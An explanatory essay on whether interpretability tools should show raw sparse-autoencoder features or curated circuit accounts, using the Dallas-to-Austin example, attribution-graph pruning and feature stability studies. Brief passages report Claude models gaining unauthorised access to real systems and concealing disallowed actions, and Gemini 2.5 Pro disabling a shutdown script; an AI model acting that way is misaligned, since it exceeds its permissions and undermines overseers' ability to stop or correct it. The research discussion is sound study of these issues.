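# Should interpretability tools present raw features or curated stories about circuits?

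## What does an interpretability tool show, and what is a circuit account?

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, and engineers do not write the rules it follows, so the computation comes with no description that a person could read. Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, tries to find such a description by studying the network's internal parts. Its tools record what those parts do on a given input. They can present the results in a form close to the measurements, as lists of numbers or example texts, or as a short account in words with a simple diagram.

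Much of this work concerns language models. A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Each of its layers has two main components. Attention carries information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. The MLP consists of neurons, computing units that each output one number, called an activation, for a given input.

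Researchers mostly work with features instead of individual neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (sometimes a single unit) that is active on some inputs and that people interpret as representing something, such as the state of Texas.

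To find features, researchers train a second network. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features at a time. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective, in essence:

L = E[ ‖h − b − D·f(h)‖² + λ·Ω(f(h)) ]

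Here h is the list of activations at one place in the model, f(h) is the list of feature activations computed from it, D holds one direction per feature, and b is a constant offset. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, Ω penalises having many active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The formula has no term for whether a person can interpret a feature. Many features are still interpretable, but that is an empirical finding that needs checking for each feature.

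A transcoder has the same components but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its sparse features imitate the layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. This lets researchers trace how one feature feeds another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained one with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. An average of 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

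A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together cause a behaviour. A circuit account describes, in words or a simplified diagram, what those parts do and how they produce the behaviour.

### From activations to an account

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", which it gave a probability of 98%. A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Other groups repeated the example on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose internals anyone can inspect.

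An interpretability tool's least processed output is a table of feature activations. On Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, recorded an activation of 3.6 for one feature in layer 20 on the prompt's last word, "is". A reader can't interpret that number on its own. It also depends on the transcoder's size and the strength of its sparsity penalty, which people chose, and on the features that training produced. The table leaves out any part of the model's activity that those features can't reconstruct.

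To help users interpret the number, a tool adds activating examples, which are passages on which the feature is active. The software runs the model over a large body of text, sorts the passages by how strongly the feature responds and displays a sample, often only the strongest. Many tools also list the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. An algorithm selects the passages by a rule its designers wrote, and it leaves out nearly all of those on which the feature is active. Examples can change how a feature is interpreted. On the Dallas prompt alone, the layer-20 feature looks like a detector for the word "is". Birardi and Paulo ran it on five more prompts, which a language model wrote for the purpose, and it also peaked on "the" and "as". Its highest value, about 63, was on the "the" in "the capital city".

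A feature label condenses such evidence into a few words. Birardi and Paulo's procedure named this feature "Say (capital)", meaning that it pushes the model to output the word "capital". One of their measurements allows another reading, since the feature reached 26.3 on the "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", where the next word is the name of a capital. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every feature description as a hypothesis, and they consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples.

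A person or a language model writes the label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but found human ones generally more reliable. Both kinds of label leave out detail. One of the Texas features in the Haiku example responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its connection to law matters little for the Dallas prompt but could matter a good deal for a different one.

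Labels describe features one at a time. An attribution graph puts together the features active on a single prompt, with edges for their estimated effects on each other and on the output. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes. An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the features fail to reproduce. It feeds into other nodes, but it has no inputs and nobody can interpret it, so a path traced back to one ends there. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

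A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two on that prompt. The edges coming into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph divides each feature's activity among its causes.

An algorithm computes all of this, using simplifications that people chose. It holds the model's attention patterns fixed to keep the connections linear, so the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even where their inactivity affected the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, far too many for a person to read.

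A second algorithm then prunes the graph. It ranks nodes and edges by their direct and indirect influence on the output and discards the weakest. A person sets the cut-off, and users of *circuit-tracer*, a public library for making these graphs (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), choose it themselves. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically removes nine-tenths of a graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by a fifth. For one acronym prompt, they reported results at a series of cut-offs. The loosest kept 236 nodes with a completeness score of 0.87, and the tightest kept 27 with a score of 0.58. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by their influence, that does not come from error nodes or pruned nodes. The Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B still contained 1,182 features after its own influence cut-off.

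The next reduction, merging features into named groups called supernodes, is mostly a matter of human judgement. Lindsey and colleagues built their "capital" supernode from four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", a feature that responds to words for "capital" in several languages, and a few others. They included a feature that activates on landmarks in central Texas in their "say Austin" supernode because its most relevant effect on this prompt is to make the token "Austin" more likely. Ameisen and colleagues chose how to group features based on the claim they were making about the mechanism. No automated method that they tried covered all the groupings they needed, but *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has since used a language-model pipeline to recover the middle step on 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one.

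Birardi and Paulo quantify what is lost in the merging. Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features and circuits, hosts a human-annotated version of the Gemma graph that keeps 21 features in five supernodes. Its completeness is 0.70, but only 30% of the influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output passes through those 21 features.

In the circuit account, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features while, in parallel, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues decide what to include in this account, and they acknowledge that their diagrams are "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The main chain leaves out the error nodes and a feature late in the model that makes "Austin" *less* likely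 in situations where it is the probable next word.

It also leaves out the shortcut, a direct edge in the graph from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that does not pass through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues list this edge among the graph's paths and conclude that two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning coexist in the model. Anthropic's article for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), gives the same example without the shortcut and describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". A reader of the article would conclude that the model uses only two-step reasoning.

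### How researchers tested the Dallas account

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for the MLPs. Error nodes add back what the transcoders miss, so its output exactly matches the original model's on the prompt being studied, but the replacement could compute that output differently. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model computes, as opposed to what sounds plausible. Researchers test faithfulness by intervening on the original model and observing what changes. They can ablate a component, by switching it off or replacing its output, or steer a feature, by raising or lowering its activation.

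Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects. They then inhibited each supernode in turn by setting its features to minus two times their normal activation, a stronger intervention than setting them to zero. When they inhibited "Dallas", activity in the "Texas" and "say Austin" features fell to zero, while the "say a capital" features were largely unchanged. The model's top completions became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are capitals of the wrong states. When they inhibited "say a capital" instead, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

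A second experiment replaced the middle step. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features, and activated the "California" ones at twice their usual strength. The model's output changed to "Sacramento" (97%). The same method with Georgia features produced "Atlanta" (78%). Features for places that are not US states had to be activated at eight times their usual strength. At that level, British Columbia features produced "Victoria", China features produced "Beijing", and Byzantine Empire features produced "Constantinople".

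The swap is better evidence for the "Texas" step than inhibiting "Dallas" is. "Dallas" feeds both the two-step path and the shortcut, so inhibiting it weakens both and doesn't distinguish between them. The swap changes the output while leaving the "Dallas" features active, so the middle step has control over the answer. But pushing features to twice their usual strength cannot show how much of the ordinary 98% comes through the shortcut.

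Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method, and outsiders soon re-examined the same example. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations reported in a joint post in August 2025 that Gemma-2-2B also goes through "Texas" on a near-identical prompt, and that it too has shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, suppressed the "Texas" supernode on Neuronpedia and got "Albany"; adding a California feature gave "Sacramento". Lin called this strong evidence for the account but not proof.

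In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the question through the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, without using transcoders. Their algorithm found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer. They picked 23 of these by hand for their especially meaningful descriptions, and the 23 fell into six groups that match those in the Haiku account. Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer. The similarity between the two accounts is reassuring because they come from different models and different units. However, the match in categories is weaker evidence than the steering, because the people who picked the neurons already knew which categories the earlier work had found.

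### Where should a tool stop?

"Raw features" and "curated stories" are two ends of a long sequence, and a tool can stop anywhere along it or show several stages at once. Hanna and colleagues describe an interface that shows the whole pruned graph, the activating examples of whichever feature the user selects, and a panel where the user can pin features and merge them into supernodes. Tool designers therefore have to decide how much selecting, naming and merging to do before the reader sees anything, and how much of the discarded material to keep available.

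Whether a tool should present raw features or a curated account may depend on the reader. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar behaviour does not know in advance which features matter, and someone else's grouping may hide one that does. An auditor checking whether a model is doing something dangerous has to care about what the account omits. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could well miss safety-relevant computation, and it gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Members of the public will mostly see a sentence or two and a diagram, and few will open the graph behind it. The choice for each reader depends on whether an account gives them a more accurate picture of the model than the features would, after weighing the false beliefs it may cause against the hours of reading it saves.

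## What is the case for accounts, and what is the case for leaving output open?

Researchers disagree about when someone should write an account, who it is for and how far a reader should trust it, but hardly anyone argues that tools should show only features or only accounts. The camps also share members. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic led the paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses heavily simplified diagrams. He then joined Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath in arguing for looking inside models with as few assumptions as possible. About four months later, Nanda's team defended a third view, that neither form is good in itself and that researchers should judge a method by what it lets them do.

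### The case for accounts

Reading raw output takes a long time. The Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B had 1,182 features left after its influence cut-off. At one minute per feature, reading every feature's activating examples would take almost twenty hours for a single short sentence, before starting on the edges. Lindsey and colleagues describe their interface for exploring graphs as "fairly complex" and warn that it takes time to learn. Activations that nobody has broken down into features are even harder to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call them "opaque to a human reader" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their system translates activations into text, although its training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

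The time it takes to read the output is a good reason to condense it, but doesn't show that the condensed version is accurate. A tool can also save time by sorting, searching and filtering features, without giving an account of what they do together.

Researchers also have to tell other people what they have found. Lindsey and colleagues say they simplify to communicate clearly, and they wrote the paper so that readers can follow its key results without opening a graph. Next to each case-study figure, they published the interactive graph that their own team uses, and they encourage readers to try it. Publishing these graphs answers the charge of hiding the evidence, but it does less for readers who will not spend time on them and who most need the diagram.

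In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published by Anthropic on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey sees a growing need for root-cause analysis and for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". A regulator or newspaper reader who wants to know why a model acted this way needs an explanation in sentences, which a list of features does not provide.

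Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is a public explanation of this kind, though it doesn't describe circuits. In July the company had reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anyone can understand that explanation, but Anthropic gave it before finishing its in-depth analysis, and the public cannot inspect these models' activations. The company said it planned an independent review by METR, an organisation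 that evaluates AI models. When a model is closed, a reviewer with access has to do the checking that other researchers could do themselves with a published graph.

There is also a philosophical argument that a simplified account need not be second best. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. A biologist may study an ecosystem, an organ or a molecule, and none of these levels is the only real mechanism. Which level matters most depends on what the researcher wants to do. Williams and colleagues would judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their argument defends accounts that are coarse, but not ones that are wrong at their own level. It concerns explanations for theorists, which they treat as a separate goal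 from explaining models to non-specialists.

Another advantage of accounts is that researchers can derive predictions from them and test those predictions. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, with rhyme features and meaning features combining at the last word to favour "rabbit". But the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. So they wrote a different account, in which the model settles on candidate rhymes first and writes towards one of them. If that is right, interfering with those features at the line break should change the rhyme. They tried suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a "green" feature at different positions, and this had an effect only at the line break.

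Both sides can use this case. Without a definite claim about planning, nobody would have known which features to suppress or where. But the researchers' first idea was wrong, and they found that out because the graph included features they had not been looking for.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised the question of how strict such predictions need to be. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they complained that the field relied on intuition and seldom stated hypotheses with concrete null and alternative outcomes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies their standard and finds that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to meeting it, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. A fully falsifiable claim would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. The couplet test meets these requirements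 fairly well, because an effect at another position would have counted against the account. "Inhibiting Texas should make Austin less likely" is a weaker prediction, because almost any drop would satisfy it.

### The case for leaving output open

In the joint post of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying a model's internals. With a supervised method, researchers test for something they have already named, for example by training a probe, a simple classifier that looks for one concept in the activations. With an unsupervised method, such as a sparse autoencoder, they let the algorithm find patterns without naming them first. Lindsey and colleagues argue that unsupervised methods are needed because mechanisms inside models are often surprising and hard to guess, so somebody first has to look at the data with as few assumptions as possible. They compare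 this to the cataloguing of finch beaks that led to the theory of evolution.

One of the post's examples shows what a tidy account might lose. Researchers at the company Goodfire gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. Some features helped by suppressing numbers below 11 and promoting larger ones. Another promoted even numbers when the input was odd, which doesn't help with the task. A person explaining how GPT-2 compares years would have good reason to leave that feature out, and it is hard to imagine anyone building a probe for it.

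In the post, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues want to follow the output with targeted experiments once there is a hypothesis, and they list limits that a reader of bare graphs would run into. A graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To explain the general case, someone has to compare many graphs and work out what they share, and the result is an account. Even an approach with "few assumptions" makes some. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, for example, Cammarata would rather study a network's own neurons than the features of a second model trained to approximate it.

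Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a narrower and more convincing argument for open-ended search. They argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when nobody can name the concept yet. The poor results they cite all come from tasks where somebody names the concept first. On 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers built on a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. In an evaluation using a list of 500 concepts, plain prompting beat the autoencoder both at detecting a concept and at making a model mention it.

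One procedure starts with news headlines and data on how many readers engaged with each. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines and select the features that predict engagement. A language model describes the features in words only after they have been selected. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included prompting a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. A similar study examined the human judgements that companies use to train chatbots. It found that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that stressed environmental sustainability. Researchers working from a list of concepts drawn up in advance could easily have missed both patterns.

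Researchers select the feature statistically before anyone names it, so the name cannot influence the choice. They can then search the headlines for the named concept and check, without the autoencoder, whether it goes with engagement. An unreliable feature therefore wastes some time but need not invalidate the conclusion. This check is less complete for claims about a model's mechanism. A feature can be active during addition without affecting the answer, so a circuit claim still needs an intervention. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. An auditor checking whether a model is lying, for example, starts with a known concept.

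### Where confirmation bias can enter

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and remember evidence that fits what one already believes. Leavitt and Morcos point out that cherry-picking can be unintentional, and they warn of "researcher degrees of freedom", the many small decisions about data and comparisons that can lead to a misleading conclusion. Making a circuit account involves at least six such decisions, and a belief formed at one carries over to the next.

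Selection can start with the prompt. People who suspect that a model reasons in two steps will try a question that a person would answer in two steps, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. The resulting graph covers only that prompt, so it will not show whether the model answers most similar questions from memory.

Next the researcher decides which features to read, since few people will open all 1,182. Someone looking for Texas will open the nodes that seem to concern places. They will carefully read the features that fit their idea and skim or skip the rest.

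A feature's activating examples often fit more than one label. A feature that is active on passages about Texas law could be labeled "Texas" or "law", and a person with the Dallas prompt in mind will write "Texas". That label may be right for this prompt, but it then looks like independent evidence for the step that suggested it.

How researchers group features can change the mechanism their account describes. Lindsey and colleagues put a feature for landmarks in central Texas in the "say Austin" group, so any input it receives from "Dallas" features counts as part of the shortcut. Had they put it in the "Texas" group, the same input would have counted towards two-step reasoning. They had a reason for their choice, but a researcher who favoured one account could also find reasons for a grouping that supports it.

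Researchers already have a diagram when they run their first experiment, so they naturally test its arrows and may not test paths it leaves out. Some comparisons also cannot fail. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their technique guarantees that effects on features before the layer where they intervene will match the direct effects in the graph. Partly for this reason, they give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. They also fixed labels and groups in advance, and they tried to run validation experiments only after choosing their case studies, which makes it harder to pick cases because their tests succeed.

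The last decision is what to publish. Lindsey and colleagues took their paper's cases from the quarter or so of prompts that had given them satisfying insight, and they call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

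The researchers therefore offer the cases as existence proofs, or evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. One real case of planning is enough to support such a claim, however many prompts they set aside. Selecting cases would seriously weaken a claim about what the model usually does, and a reader who sees only the diagram can easily mistake the first kind of claim for the second. The published graphs don't help with this, since they accompany the selected cases. The figure of a quarter also depends on the researchers' own judgement of what is "satisfying". They may be satisfied sooner by an account that matches their expectations, though the couplet shows that a surprising one can satisfy them too.

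### When the reader supplies the story

People who look at unlabelled output still form an account of it. They choose what to look at, name it and connect it with other things, but they do so privately, where nobody can test the result. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots.

Leavitt and Morcos's main example is the saliency map, a heatmap that marks the parts of an image most relevant to a model's output. The map has no caption, so a viewer who sees a cat's ears highlighted concludes that the model recognises cats by their ears. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested a set of saliency methods on networks whose parameters they had randomised and on networks they had trained with shuffled labels. Many of the methods produced nearly the same maps as they did for normally trained networks. The maps also looked much like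 the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes and uses no information about the model. Edges catch people's attention, so viewers saw a sensible reason, "the answer we wanted to hear" in Leavitt and Morcos's words, in maps that mostly reflected the image.

A single example can mislead in the same way. Suppose a neuron responds to random visual noise, like the static on an old television. An algorithm meant to generate the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square. A viewer would conclude that the neuron detects grey, even though the images that excite it most look nothing like a grey square.

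Leavitt and Morcos would let researchers keep using intuition and pictures, but want them to turn the intuition into a falsifiable hypothesis, quantify it, and run controlled experiments on whether the output helps people at all. That favours writing the account down. Other groups could re-examine the Dallas example, and report the shortcut in a second model, because Anthropic had published a definite claim. But a mistaken diagram in a famous paper may mislead thousands of people before anyone corrects it, where a mistaken private belief would mislead only one.

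### Judging methods by what people can do with them

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. They had found it "easy to fool ourselves", so they propose using proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that give empirical feedback and track progress towards the real goal. On this view, neither features nor accounts are better in general, and researchers should use whichever helps them succeed, starting with the simplest method.

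The team reached this position partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, its members measured progress by how well an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and they now think they learned little from that. They learned more when their prediction that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data proved mostly false. Much like Peng and colleagues, they conclude that autoencoders are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that someone who already knows what they want to study does better to build a dataset for it.

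One study of shutdown resistance relied on the model's written reasoning and used no features. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. To test this account, they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied. The test could have failed, so the result supports the account, but it doesn't quite prove it, since the model might have complied just because the new instruction was firmer.

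Nanda and colleagues recognise the risk that people will optimise for the task and lose sight of the goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Critics object to the approach itself. In a comment on the post, one reader doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability methods carry extra overhead and still have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. The methods that win this competition survive, whether or not they produce understanding.

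A task can test understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept as a test any falsifiable prediction that follows from an interpretation, and they cite an experiment in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. Lindsey told them that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. His team has since moved closer to their view, and he reports that it now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

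The hidden-goal experiment could also compare the two kinds of tool. One group of investigators would get features with their activating examples, and another would get circuit accounts. The organisers would record how many in each group found the goal, how long they took and how many confidently named a wrong one.

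## Are raw features free of interpretation?

People who receive a list of features instead of a circuit account still depend on researchers' decisions. Before anyone reads an activating example, they have chosen which part of the model to examine, how many features to look for and how strongly to penalise feature activity. Different choices can produce different features from the same model.

### How training decides which features exist

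The general formula for training a sparse autoencoder leaves the sparsity term open. A common choice is to add up the activations of all the features. For one list of model activations h, the quantity that training tries to minimise is then

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the non-negative activation of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's unit-length direction, and b is a constant offset. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) gives the activations as f = τ(W(h − b) + c), where W and c are learned and τ sets negative or weak responses to zero. Another common design, TopK, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

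Researchers choose the number of features m (the size of the "dictionary") and either λ or k. They cannot calculate the right values, which gives some support to the charge, discussed in *Methodological disaster zone*, that training these networks is more art than science.

Dictionary size affects how finely the features divide a subject. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three when they trained a larger dictionary, an effect researchers call splitting. One of the three responded mainly to digits. Neither dictionary is wrong, but only the larger one would lead a reader to say that the model distinguishes kinds of base64 rather than just recognising it.

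The sparsity penalty can also make a feature's label slightly false. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short", and that both are present at strength 1 whenever "short" appears. Two separate features can rebuild this exactly with a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can also rebuild it exactly, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The penalty favors the single feature, which has the lower total, so the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues named this effect absorption in 2024. A feature's activating examples don't reveal absorption, because they show only where the feature is active. Arora and colleagues list splitting and absorption among the faults of learned features.

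### Addition: a helix or a lookup table?

Two studies of how language models add small numbers show how much the choice of method can matter. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that each number's activations lie on a kind of helix. One part of the representation grows with the number, and other parts go round in circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by adding their angles, which the standard identities make possible:

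cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

In the sum 36 + 59, each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, where the answer, 95, sits with the other numbers ending in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoders and described the computation quite differently, without angles. One feature in their graph is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. They compare such features to entries in a lookup table. A parallel path estimates the rough size of the sum, and the two together give 95.

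The models differ, so the mechanisms may too. But an autoencoder trained for sparsity could also turn a circle into a table of separate features. If the ten digits were spaced evenly round a circle of radius 1, an autoencoder could represent them with four features, for up, down, left and right (it needs both directions because activations can't be negative). Most digits would need two active features, and the total activation would average 1.26 per digit. Ten features, one for each digit, would rebuild the same points exactly with a total activation of 1 per digit. A sparsity penalty on total activation therefore favours the ten separate features over the four that describe the circle.

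A reader of the ten-feature dictionary would see "ends in 5", "ends in 6" and so on, without learning that 6 lies between 5 and 7. The dictionary still contains this information, because neighbouring features have similar directions (their cosine similarity is 0.81), but activating examples don't show directions. Dictionary size also affects what the reader sees. If the autoencoder had only five features, it could assign one to each even digit, and a 5 would appear as the features for 4 and 6 both active at 0.62. A reader might then conclude that the model confuses 5 with its neighbours.

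A transcoder is under the same pressure when it imitates a layer that combines two digits. If it has one feature for each pair of last digits, the features form a table of 100 entries, with only one active at a time.

The helix also depends on assumptions. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose a family of curves and fitted it to the activations, much as the transcoder's designers chose sparsity. The two descriptions may even be compatible. Turning a number by 36 degrees on the circle should raise the last digit of the answer by one whether the model adds angles or the turn merely activates the next entry in a table. Bolik and colleagues cite the helix among several results suggesting that some of what models represent lies on curved surfaces with several dimensions. A list of separate features shows such a surface poorly, even if each entry is accurate.

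### Do the same features come back?

If features belonged entirely to the model, they should persist despite small changes in the input or the training run. Two studies from 2026 tested this.

Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding up to five adjectives in front of it. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which features were active on the noun. The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the bare noun, and this share grew as they added more adjectives. They had expected those features to stay active while others joined them, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They saw broadly similar trends in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

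Absorption could explain this if a specific feature took over from a general one. But the losses were much the same in Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption. In the middle layers, around 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so much of the information had been present but no longer appeared in the noun's features. The model may also really represent a noun differently after an adjective, in which case the features are right and the expectation was wrong. In synthetic data, where Bolik and colleagues knew the true features and combined two at a time, wide enough autoencoders mostly kept both sets, so the method can preserve features in principle. In a real model, a missing "shovel" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents the shovel.

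Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features recurred between runs on one Llama model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, later tested whether the most important features recur more reliably than the rest. They trained TopK autoencoders on ten language models, usually five per model, using the same data but different random seeds, which set an autoencoder's starting values. They ranked each feature by how much worse the model predicted text when they set the feature to zero, and counted it as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in another run.

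In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features, the ones a researcher would look at first, failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

They traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often nearly the same regardless of the text. Because of them, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer's activations. An autoencoder can rebuild one direction in many ways. It can use one feature pointing in that direction with an activation of 1, or two features pointing 60 degrees away on opposite sides, each with an activation of 1, so that their sideways parts cancel. TopK limits only the number of active features, so different runs settle on different combinations. Setting one feature in a combination to zero disrupts the cancellation, which damages the model's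 predictions and makes the feature look important.

A penalty on total activation is 2 for the pair and 1 for the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the TopK objective on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Two autoencoders can therefore look equally good on the usual measures but give a reader almost entirely different lists of important features.

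The usual reconstruction score can mislead as well. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variation and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

(unexplained share outside that direction) ÷ (total unexplained share) ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained.

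The problem does not affect every model. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. The results also depend on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activation with another of its nonzero values, instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. They also offer a fix that requires no retraining, which is to leave out of the ranking any features that partly align with the dominant direction. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then recur.

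Even after Delisle and Tan's more thorough repair, which trains the autoencoder with the dominant direction removed, only 44% to 68% of all features recur. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that features span largely the same regions of activation space from run to run, even where the individual features differ. On that evidence, the autoencoders find real structure but divide it up differently each time.

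### Are neurons a rawer unit?

Neurons avoid many of these problems because they are part of the model itself. Nobody has to train a second network, choose a dictionary size or add error nodes. The objection to using neurons has been that most seemed unreadable, but several 2026 studies dispute that.

Cammarata published the best-known of these in October. He treats each neuron as having two poles, its positive and negative activations. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes some of the difference to newer models and better tools, but he also thinks that he and others misread the early evidence,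 including a famous circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into dog neurons.

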